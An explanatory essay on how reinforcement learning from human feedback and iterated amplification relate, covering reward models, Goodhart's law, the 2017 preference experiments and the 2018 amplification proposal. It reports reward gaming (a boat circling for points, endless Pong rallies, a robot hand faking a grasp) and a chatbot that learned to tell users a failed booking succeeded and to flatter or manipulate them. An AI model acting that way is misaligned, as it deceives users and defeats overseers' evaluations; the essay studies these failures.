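# Iterated amplification and reinforcement learning from human feedback: how the two alignment methods are related

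## Where a training signal comes from, and why human judgement runs out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare or rate the outputs, a separate model learns to predict their verdicts, and training pushes the system towards outputs that this model scores highly. Iterated amplification is a proposal for tasks that people can no longer judge well enough unaided. A person works on the task with several copies of the system as assistants, and the system trains on what they produce together. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, was first author of both a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and the 2018 paper that set out amplification. RLHF became a standard stage in building chatbots, while amplification in its 2018 form stalled. People disagree about whether the two are stages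 of one approach or separate ideas that share an author.

### Models, policies and rewards

Suppose a city wants software that reads a proposed transit plan and writes a review of it. The software is a *model*, a program with a very large number of values that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning also calls the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Here the situation is the plan and the action is the review.

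*Supervised learning* needs examples with the right answer attached. The developers could collect several hundred old plans, note whether each line came in on budget, and adjust the model until its predictions match the record. If the right answer is whatever a skilled person did, supervised learning amounts to *imitation*. The model learns to write the review an experienced planner would have written, and it also picks up the planner's blind spots.

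In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes a review without a worked answer to imitate. Someone or something gives the review a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring reviews more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Imitation requires somebody to write good reviews, while reinforcement learning only requires somebody who can recognise them. Much of the appeal of RLHF is that recognising a good review is often easier than writing one.

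Developers of language models now use these methods in sequence. Yang, Zehr and colleagues describe a near-standard pipeline in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. It then goes through supervised fine-tuning on chosen pairs of instructions and responses, followed by training on preferences, using RLHF or a related method. The reward in that last stage can combine several considerations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among those behind the company's reward signals, and says that their relative weights shape the resulting model.

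### Three sources of a training signal

Textbook machine learning mostly takes labels or rewards as given. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the post that announced the method, Christiano and Dario Amodei asked where these labels and rewards come from. They used *training signal* to mean any way of evaluating how well a system is doing that helps it learn, including both.

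Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sorted tasks by the answer to that question. Their first table crosses three sources of signal with the two kinds of learning:

| | An algorithm | A human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

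The transit reviewer's work falls into all three columns. A short script can check that the review adds up the plan's costs correctly, with no person involved. A council member can judge by reading the review whether it is clear and answers what the council asked, which no script can do. But neither a script nor a council member reading the review can determine whether this plan would serve the city better than the rival plan over the next thirty years, which is what the council actually cares about.

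Christiano and colleagues described tasks of this last sort as "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can't perform them or take in enough of the relevant information to judge how well a system performed them. Their other examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. The outcome of such a task does eventually show how well the system did, but it can take a long time. They noted that a developer who wanted to learn from how transit systems turn out would wait ten years for each new data point.

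In 2018, most machine learning fell into the table's cells for image classification and game playing. The paper described reinforcement learning from a human signal as "beginning to be explored", and its authors knew of no general method for the right-hand column. Much more work has since used reinforcement learning from a human signal, including the pipeline that Yang and colleagues describe.

The word "single" in the definition matters because a team can do work that one person can't. Cities design transit systems with teams in which one person estimates ridership, another estimates the cost of the tunnels, and a third looks for what could go wrong. Amplification divides work in the same way, but copies of the model fill most of the roles. It assumes, as OpenAI stated in its post, that a person can break a piece of the task into smaller, clearer pieces and can do the smallest pieces unaided.

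### Goodhart's law

A developer who can't get the right signal will usually settle for a *proxy*, something measurable that tends to correlate with it. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally track what students know, but when the stakes are high enough, some students find ways to gain marks without learning anything, and the marks stop tracking knowledge.

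Even a signal that an algorithm computes perfectly can be a bad proxy. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Amodei described a system they had trained to play a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets as they reappeared, while it caught fire and rammed other boats. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without needing to finish the race. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented this, since anyone watching could see that the boat wasn't racing. This is a fair argument for using human feedback on tasks that people can judge by watching.

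The law makes a definite claim about the shape of the failure. Write $R_0$ for the true reward, $R_1$ for the proxy, and $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward $R$ that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect. Train a series of policies $\pi_\lambda$ on the proxy alone, with the optimisation pressure $\lambda$ rising from 0 to 1. A Goodhart drop has occurred if

$$J_{R_0}(\pi_1) < \max_{\lambda} J_{R_0}(\pi_\lambda),$$

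so that the policy trained hardest on the proxy does worse by the true measure than some policy trained less hard. Karwowski and colleagues looked for such drops in 30,400 runs on small artificial problems, such as finding a way across a grid, and found them in 19.3 per cent. They built their true and proxy rewards from random draws, so the figure says little about how often a chatbot would suffer the same fate. It does mean that a reversal takes no exotic bad luck, and that many imperfect proxies are safe to push on.

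For language models the standard measurement is older. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a "true" judge that they could consult as often as they liked, so they replaced the humans with a large "gold" model. They trained smaller models to predict its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The score from the small model kept climbing. The gold score rose and then fell. In the simpler of their two set-ups, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the small model picks the best, the gold score followed

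$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selection has moved the answers from those the model gave at the start, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the small model. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the gain has gone. Training by reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different formula with the same rise and fall.

Gao and colleagues showed that ordinary noise in the small model's predictions would not produce the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus well-behaved random error, optimising harder would still bring gains, only smaller ones than expected. A decline means that the error is not so well behaved, or that optimisation has reached outputs where the proxy no longer tracks the true reward. The usual term for this is *overoptimisation*, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026)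 defines as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. Gao and colleagues could see where true reward peaked because they had the gold judge. No such judge exists for the thirty-year value of a transit plan, so a developer watching only the proxy would see steady progress even past the peak.

### The case of user satisfaction

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the danger with user-reported satisfaction. It is easy to collect and a plausible proxy for long-term benefit to society, which is very hard to measure. They warned that if developers maximise it by reinforcement learning, the system may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A transit reviewer trained this way would tend to praise whatever plan the mayor submitted, and it would receive excellent ratings for years before any trains ran.

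In 2018 that was a thought experiment, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran something close to it in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, only 2 per cent of users would reward encouragement of a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to identify those users and encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice. Because the users were language models instructed to react in particular ways, the experiment shows what such ratings can teach but not how often real people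 give them.

People seem to reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had volunteers discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those who used the flattering version became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the work to three experiments with 2,405 participants, and again a single conversation reduced people's willingness to repair the conflict.

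OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Tests before release looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI judged that the ratings had probably amplified the shift, but it had changed several things at once and offered this only as an early assessment. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy but takes longer to collect.

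There is evidence that human ratings are not generally to blame for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three models whose developers had published every intermediate version. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training, which came later. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. So a chatbot's flattery alone is poor evidence that optimising a human signal went wrong. But the finding doesn't cover the case Christiano and colleagues had in mind, because none of the three models was trained on the satisfaction of its own users.

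The users in these examples could say whether they liked an answer, but not whether it was true, as with the failed booking, or whether it would do them good. The same distinction applies to the transit review. RLHF can train a reviewer to be clear and responsive, because a council member can judge those qualities. If the council member rates which of two plans is better for the city, RLHF will still run, but it will train the reviewer to produce whatever looks convincing to a council member. Amplification was a proposal for improving human judgement before training on it.

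### What "one research line" can mean

Claims that RLHF and amplification belong together run into trouble because people mean different things by it.

Sometimes the claim that the two methods are related is about people and their intentions. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both the 2017 and the 2018 papers. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had expected simple versions of RLHF to run into difficulties, and that he worked on it between 2017 and 2020 partly to make research on remedies such as amplification possible. This history explains the order in which the work happened, but it doesn't show that the two methods have any technical feature in common.

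Another claim is that the methods share parts. One can check this by looking at the algorithms, but the early documents don't quite agree. OpenAI wrote in its post that amplification "builds on our work on human feedback, by implementing a reward prediction system". Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning in their reported experiments, with no learned reward, and wrote only that they suspected many important applications would use a learned reward.

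The success of RLHF is only limited evidence that amplification will work. Amplification assumes that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone, and RLHF doesn't need this assumption. If people rate a model's transit reviews highly for clarity, that doesn't show whether a planner with ten copies of the model would choose between two plans more wisely than one copy would. The 2018 experiments didn't test the assumption on people either, because a hand-written algorithm took the human's place. RLHF did show that models can learn from a practical number of human judgements, and any version of amplification that learns its reward from a person with assistants depends on this too.

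## Learning a reward from human comparisons, up to 2017

The experiment that made RLHF practical for deep learning was published in June 2017. By then, researchers outside AI alignment had been training software on people's judgements for more than fifteen years, and Christiano had already published the main idea of amplification. The best-known paper on human preferences dates from 2017 and the best-known one on amplification from 2018, but those dates are misleading about which idea came first and who originated each.

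### Teaching machines by hand

*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, lists work from as early as 2001 that treated human feedback as a reward. One of the more developed early systems was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch a program play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. The program built a model of the reward this person would give and chose the move with the highest predicted reward. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, a level it reached about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a teacher. For the follow-up experiments in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) told trainers to expect only ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of real training.

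TAMER had already replaced a programmed score with a learned model of a person's judgements, but it looked only one step ahead. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as setting the discount factor, the weight a learner puts on later rewards, to 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning sets it close to 1, so the learner will accept a lower reward now for higher rewards later. Knox and Stone later tried a discount factor close to 1 too, but their method needed a model of how the environment would respond to each action.

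Other researchers did not model the human. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained the controller of a simulated artificial arm, which took its commands from electrical signals in a person's muscles. A user saw the arm's current position with the target position drawn over it, and pressed keys to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. If the user pressed nothing, the reward was zero. After less than ten minutes of the user's time, the elbow and wrist followed their targets for most of the test. However, the arm could learn only while somebody watched it.

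Another problem with asking people for scores is that the scores depend on what people have come to expect of the learner. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where they recruited people online to train a virtual dog to cross a grid. They fixed the dog's behaviour in advance so that everyone saw it take the same mediocre route in the last round. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had earlier watched the dog do badly gave the first step of this route 9.8 on average, while those who had watched it do well gave it −10.8. TAMER's model, by contrast, assumes that a score describes the action alone. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm that treats feedback as a comment on whether an action improves on the learner's usual behaviour, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

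Asking which of two behaviours is better should avoid some of this trouble, because the same expectations apply to both. That idea wasn't new in 2017 either, so RLHF did not begin with Christiano or with research on AI alignment. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback much as Aaron Wilson and others had in 2012. Akrour's group worked on small problems and described behaviour with hand-chosen features, while Wilson's group used simulated judges. Christiano and colleagues said their own contribution was scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, where large neural networks learn much more complex behaviour.

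### Approval-directed agents

Christiano came to human judgement from a different question. When most thinking about AI safety concerned machines that pursue goals, he asked whether a machine could be useful without having one. His essay, first posted on 1 December 2014 and preserved in a copy on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and a machine called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called Hugh the *overseer*, a term now used for whoever supplies the training signal.

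Apart from the words "at length", this is very close to the rule in Knox and Stone's program TAMER, which also predicted a person's rating of each action and took the action with the highest predicted rating. But TAMER's trainer reacted in real time, whereas Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so he can have hours to think about a decision that Arthur makes in an instant.

Hugh needs the time because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the quality of the decisions can't exceed the ability of the weaker party. If Hugh plays chess badly, Arthur will make moves that look good to a bad player. Christiano proposed making Hugh a better judge by giving him more time, hindsight, powerful computers or many assistants. Arthur could be one of the assistants, and could even oversee a more capable successor.

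In a second post, from 21 December 2014, Christiano turned this suggestion into a procedure. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one that is smarter still. Hugh therefore consults Arthur while rating Arthur's actions. The copy of Arthur he consults is itself overseen by Hugh, who can consult Arthur again, and so on without end. The procedure doesn't require carrying out the whole regress. When Arthur proposes an action, the real Hugh sometimes rates it, and the system trains a model of his judgements on these ratings. As Arthur learns, he and Hugh together judge better, and Arthur trains on the better judgements.

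This short post outlines amplification two and a half years before the 2017 experiment. It also describes the central component of RLHF, a learned model of human ratings. Both essays were reposted in November 2018, so they can look like follow-ups to the experiment.

In 2014, Christiano doubted that a blind search over possible programs could produce an approval-directed agent, because there would be little data on approval and no control over the program's internal goals. By 2016, he had added a note withdrawing this conclusion. He now thought that one could probably build such agents with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments, and he made that case his priority.

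In his January 2017 slides, *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) applied the plan to reinforcement learning. An expert trains a weak agent, for instance by giving feedback. The expert and agent then work together, thinking for longer to find better decisions, and the cycle repeats. He called producing a reward function the "key challenge". One unsolved problem he listed was ensuring that the human and agent, given extra time, outperform the agent alone while remaining aligned. The slides list his affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with him, said that he finished his doctorate in 2017 and then went to OpenAI.

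So Christiano had written down the larger plan before the experiment, which fits his later account of his motives. But this is evidence about only one of six authors. The 2017 paper cites neither of the 2014 posts, and a reader could follow all of it without having heard of amplification.

### How the 2017 system learns

OpenAI and DeepMind did the 2017 work together. They wanted a system that could learn a task such as a backflip, which almost anyone can recognise but is hard to define in code or demonstrate by controlling a robot's joints.

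The system contains two neural networks, a policy that controls the robot and a *reward model* that predicts how good a person would find the robot's behaviour at each moment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. Software cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the robot's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls the pair a tie, or says that the two can't be compared. Another process trains the reward model to fit all the answers so far, leaving out the pairs that the person couldn't compare. These processes run in parallel. As the reward model improves, it changes what the policy learns, and the changed policy produces new behaviour for the person to judge.

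The person supplies only a choice, while the policy needs a number. To get from one to the other, let $R(a)$ be the sum of the predicted rewards over clip $a$. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the probability of a person preferring clip $a$ to clip $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{\exp R(a)}{\exp R(a) + \exp R(b)}.$$

Suppose the robot gets halfway round in clip $a$ and falls over in clip $b$, and the reward model gives them totals of 2 and 1. The formula predicts that the person will choose the half-turn with probability $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. Training penalises the reward model by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the person's choice. If the person chooses the half-turn, the penalty is about 0.31. If the person chooses the fall, the penalty is about 1.31, and training makes a stronger adjustment, raising the total for the fall and lowering the total for the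 half-turn. If the person judges the clips equally good, the penalty is the average of the two.

The probability depends only on the gap between the totals, much as the predicted result of a chess game depends on the gap between the players' Elo ratings. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random, which lowers 0.99 to about 0.94.

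A single comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. The reward model can infer the size of the difference only from how consistently people choose. The size can matter a great deal, as Christiano had pointed out in the 2014 essay. Suppose Arthur sees a 1 per cent chance that a bridge will collapse and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, since crossing is very probably the best option. Hugh should instead give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses. The 2017 paper used comparisons anyway because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In the robot tasks, reward models that learned from comparisons also worked much better than those that learned from scores.

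To save the person's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked the person to compare only the pairs the models disagreed on most. They admitted that this method was crude, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

Like Christiano's 2014 proposal, the 2017 system learns a model of a person's judgement, but it trains the policy to maximize the total reward this model predicts over many steps. The policy can therefore learn to crouch before a flip, even though crouching itself earns little reward. Neither TAMER nor Arthur adds up predicted reward over time, so in this respect the 2017 system is further from the 2014 proposal than TAMER was.

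### What it learned, and at what cost

Christiano and colleagues started with tasks that have a known score, which they hid from the system and used to grade it. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the system close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning with the real score. They used 5,500 human comparisons on each of seven Atari games, with mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the system did better with human feedback than a standard algorithm did with the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the policy something to learn from early on. In Q*bert, the system never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so I wouldn't read much into small differences between tasks.

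The more interesting tests involved behaviors that had no built-in score. The simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. With about 1,300, the Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so these results don't show how well contractors would have done. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward function written by hand in two hours produced a less elegant backflip than the comparisons did.

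While the person made those 900 comparisons, the policy trained for about 70 simulated hours. The 900 pairs of clips contain between half an hour and an hour of footage, whereas a person who rewarded the policy directly, as Pilarski's user did with the arm, would have had to watch all 70 hours.

The result's main effect was this saving. Christiano and colleagues argued that using human feedback directly as the reward is "prohibitively expensive" when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They estimated that learning a separate reward model had cut the amount of human interaction by a factor of roughly a thousand. For one Atari game, they put the computing at about $25 and the human labour at about $36, at the US minimum wage, so human judgement was no longer the overwhelming expense. People sometimes describe the result as overturning a belief that learning from human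 judgement was impractical, but TAMER and its relatives had already shown that human feedback could work on small problems.

The result was still about toy problems. Amodei described the environments as very simple, according to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). *Deep TAMER* (2017) brought Knox and Stone's approach to deep networks that September. It cites the June paper, but three months is a short time, and my guess is that deep learning from human feedback would have arrived around then even without alignment researchers.

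### Endless rallies and an empty hand

The learned reward could go wrong even on simple games. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, reported that the agent gamed its reward if people stopped giving feedback early in training. The policy kept exploring and reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model sometimes rated these too highly. In Pong, the agent learned to hit the ball back and forth indefinitely without trying to win a point, which is another example of Goodhart's law. A person who saw the rally could have marked it down, so the remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

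OpenAI's post described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators saw a flat image and approved. Collecting more comparisons would not have solved this problem, because the reward model had correctly learned the evaluators' judgement, and that judgement was wrong. Christiano had raised this possibility in 2014, when he wrote that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he didn't understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions.

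OpenAI addressed the robot problem without changing the learning method. It added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the evaluators to judge depth. The researchers could do this because they had already noticed what the evaluators were missing.

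## Iterated amplification as proposed in 2018

OpenAI announced iterated amplification in October 2018 as a proposal for tasks, such as planning a transit system or securing a large computer network, where there may be nobody who can tell what the evaluators are missing. The 2018 paper is still commonly cited for the idea. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists iterated amplification alongside recursive reward modelling, also proposed in 2018, in a major cluster of techniques for keeping very capable AI systems under control.

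### A person with several copies

Christiano and colleagues wrote $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a human H and several copies of a model X working together on one problem. X then learns from this team as it would ordinarily learn from H alone. Assembling the team is the *amplification step*, and training X on the team's output is the *distillation step*, in which X learns to answer directly on its own, without the many exchanges the team needed.

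This outline leaves open what X should learn to do, how H and the copies work together, and how X learns from the result. In the paper, X learns to answer questions, and H delegates subquestions to copies of X. H reads a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, passes it to a copy of X and reads the answer. After a fixed number of subquestions, H answers the original question. Splitting up a question in this way is called *decomposition*.

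In the paper's worked example, H has to compare two designs for a transit system. H might ask which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong with each. Each question can be split further. To compare construction costs, H or a copy of X could look for similar projects, estimate what they cost, and work out how this one differs. H then has to combine the answers, which includes deciding how much disruption from construction is acceptable in return for shorter waits. X should learn this value judgement together with the cost estimates, because both go into the final answers that X trains on.

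At the start of training, X answers at random, so the team is no better than H, and X in effect learns from H alone. As X improves, H shifts from doing the work to coordinating it. Eventually H could ask X which subquestions to ask.

Iterated amplification needs H and several copies of X to do better together than one copy alone, which Christiano and colleagues argued is a modest requirement. Even if ten copies do only 10 per cent better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so tasks don't have to split neatly into parts that can be done at the same time. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests, whereas copies of X are trained only to answer the question they are given. But the comparison overstates how much copies of X gain by working together, because an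 organisation such as a transit department benefits a lot from employing people who know different things, and every copy of X has the same knowledge.

### Applying a permutation thirteen times

The paper's simplest experiment shows how the method works. A permutation $\sigma$ of 64 elements is a table that maps each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, with no two mapped to the same number. Here $\sigma(x)$ is the entry for $x$, and $\sigma^k(x)$ is the number you reach by starting at $x$ and using the table $k$ times. X has to learn to answer questions such as "What is $\sigma^{13}(x)$?"

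H splits these questions with two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))).$$

Since $13 = 2 \cdot 6 + 1$, H first asks X for $y = \sigma^6(x)$, then asks X for $z = \sigma^6(y) = \sigma^{12}(x)$. Finally, H looks up $\sigma(z) = \sigma^{13}(x)$ in the table.

The lookup is a *primitive question*, which means H immediately receives the correct answer without going through X. H sees only the entries it asks for, while X takes in the whole table before answering. The same arrangement could let a person supervise work on a document too long for them to read.

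In the first stage of training, X's answers for $y$ and $z$ are useless, so H gets $\sigma^{13}(x)$ wrong. But H can find $\sigma^2(x)$ and $\sigma^3(x)$ with lookups alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on squares and cubes, H can answer questions about powers 4 to 7. Once X has learned those, H can answer questions about powers 8 to 15, including the thirteenth. Two more rounds extend the range to 63, the highest power in the experiment.

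Because X imitates the team, it is always a little less accurate than the team. The team is slightly less accurate on each new range than X is on the range below, because it needs several correct answers from X at once. If X is right about sixth powers 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, H will get the thirteenth power right about 90 per cent of the time. These losses needn't accumulate permanently, because X keeps training on the lower powers, and as its errors there disappear, the team's answers about higher powers improve.

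### Four processes at once

X needs far more examples than a person could produce, even with help. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained another model, $H'$, to imitate H's part in the team. $H'$ has to learn only which subquestions to ask and how to combine the answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. Training then consists of four processes that run in parallel:

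1. H answers a sample of questions with the help of the current X, and the software records each exchange as a transcript $\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$. Here $Q$ is the question, each $Q_i$ is a subquestion, each $A_i$ is the reply, and $A$ is H's final answer.
2. $H'$ trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
3. $H'$ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the help of X. The software keeps each question and final answer.
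4. X trains by supervised learning on these pairs, so that it learns to go straight from $Q$ to $A$.

The transcript for the thirteenth power contains the request for $\sigma^6(x)$, the reply $y$, the request for $\sigma^6(y)$, the reply $z$, and the lookup. $H'$ learns from such transcripts to answer a question about a thirteenth power by asking two questions about sixth powers and doing one lookup. X trains only on the original question and the final answer.

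H has to keep producing transcripts after the first few hundred because $H'$ must predict how H reacts to X's replies, and those replies change as X improves. A planner who receives gibberish about tunnel costs will act differently from one who receives a sensible estimate. The 2017 system had a similar problem, since its reward model needed new comparisons whenever the robot behaved in new ways.

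X also learns from answers it helped produce, which could make training unstable. To generate these answers, the researchers used an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, because early experiments suggested that this made training steadier.

### Humans consulting HCH

Suppose that X learned to reproduce the team's answers perfectly, so that

$$X = \text{Amplify}^H(X).$$

Asking X a question would then be the same as asking H, who can consult X, and consulting X would be the same as consulting another H who can consult X, and so on without end. Christiano had described this imagined limit in January 2016 and named it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans consulting HCH". One can picture HCH as a tree in which a person at the top receives a question and delegates subquestions to copies of that person, each of whom can delegate in the same way. Nobody could build the full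 tree, but the idea is useful for separating the question of whether such a tree would give good answers from the question of whether a model trained by amplification would come close to it.

Even a finite part of the tree soon becomes too large to run. If each person asks $k$ subquestions and the tree has $n$ levels below the top, the number of people in it is

$$1 + k + k^2 + \cdots + k^n = \frac{k^{n+1}-1}{k-1}.$$

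With three subquestions each and ten levels, that makes 88,573 people.

Distillation keeps the computation for each amplification step constant while the tree grows exponentially. After the first round, X stands in for one person working alone. In the next round, H consults three copies of X, so the team does the work of four people, and X learns to give the team's answer by itself. The team does the work of 13 people in the round after that, and 40 in the next. Each step still uses only one H (or $H'$) and three answers from X. Because X is a network of fixed size, an answer takes about as much computation in the tenth round as in the first.

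Without distillation, finding $\sigma^{13}(x)$ would take seven people (one for the thirteenth power, two for the sixth powers, and four for the cubes) and 13 lookups. Finding $\sigma^{63}(x)$ would take 31 people and 63 lookups. A trained X answers either question in one step.

A network of fixed size can't work through an exponentially large tree, so X has to find a shorter route to the same answers, and for some questions there may not be one. Christiano and colleagues expected X to learn a procedure that generally doesn't resemble H's decomposition, which only produces training data. They saw this as a strength, because working on the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole. The drawback is that the transcripts show how H reached an answer but not how X reaches one.

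### Why alignment is supposed to survive

The hope that the final X will be safe as well as capable comes mostly from Christiano's essays, which argue for it by induction. In the first round, H is the only overseer, and H's judgement is the standard. Suppose that at some later round X is trying to help H in the way H wants. A team of H and several copies of X should also be trying to do what H wants, and it should be more capable than X. If X then learns to behave as this team does, without picking up other aims, the new X will be more capable and still aligned, and the next round can start from it.

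Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) suggests that if a model starts close enough to being aligned, letting it think for longer "may make it both smarter and more aligned".

Either step of the induction could fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the amplification step in a critique published by his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, because the parts may not understand what they are jointly computing. Distillation could fail because X might match the team on the training questions but behave differently elsewhere. One commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* thought making distillation safe was the hardest part of the approach.

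The 2018 experiments measured only accuracy, so they provide no evidence for or against the induction. A model that computes powers of a permutation also has very little room to be misaligned.

### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five tasks from computer science. For each, they wrote a short program to play the part of H:

| Task | Question | What H does in one step | Calls to H |
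|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is $\sigma^k(x)$? | Asks for half the power twice, then looks up one more step if $k$ is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of the variable $x$? | Looks up the definition of $x$; if it depends on $y$ and $z$, asks for their values and combines them | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of points containing $x$? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks for that point's label | 20,000 |
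| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Asks for the first point on the route, asks how far that point is from $y$, and adds one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of $f$ add up to over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fills the first blank with 0 and then with 1, asks for both sums, and adds them | 10,000 |

Under the full rule for shortest paths, H looks for the first point on the route from $x$ to $y$ by asking X that same question. H also gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of $x$. It checks whether both candidates are next to $x$, and if they are, it asks about distances and keeps the closer one. An ordinary recursive program that followed this rule would never finish, because answering the question requires asking it again. Amplification can use the rule because X always gives some answer, however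 bad, and H only has to improve on it. So amplification doesn't strictly require H to break a problem into smaller problems, as long as H can turn X's current guesses into better ones.

The researchers started each task at size 8 and increased the size, up to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85 per cent of the team's answers. For comparison, they trained models by ordinary supervised learning on the true answers, with the same gradual increase in size. Amplification solved all five tasks, at worst somewhat more slowly than supervised learning. It could hardly have been expected to do better, because only supervised learning had the correct answers. OpenAI explained in its announcement that the aim was to match supervised learning with less information.

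Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. That is roughly a thousandfold reduction in what an expert would have to provide, about the same as the 2017 paper claimed for its reward model. X itself trained on no fewer examples and needed slightly more training steps than with supervised learning, but $H'$ and the copies of X produced those examples.

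Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both X and $H'$, and X trained on each answer about ten times before the software discarded it. Generating the answers therefore took about as much computation as training on them, roughly doubling the total per question. A separate machine generated the answers in parallel, so training didn't take longer overall.

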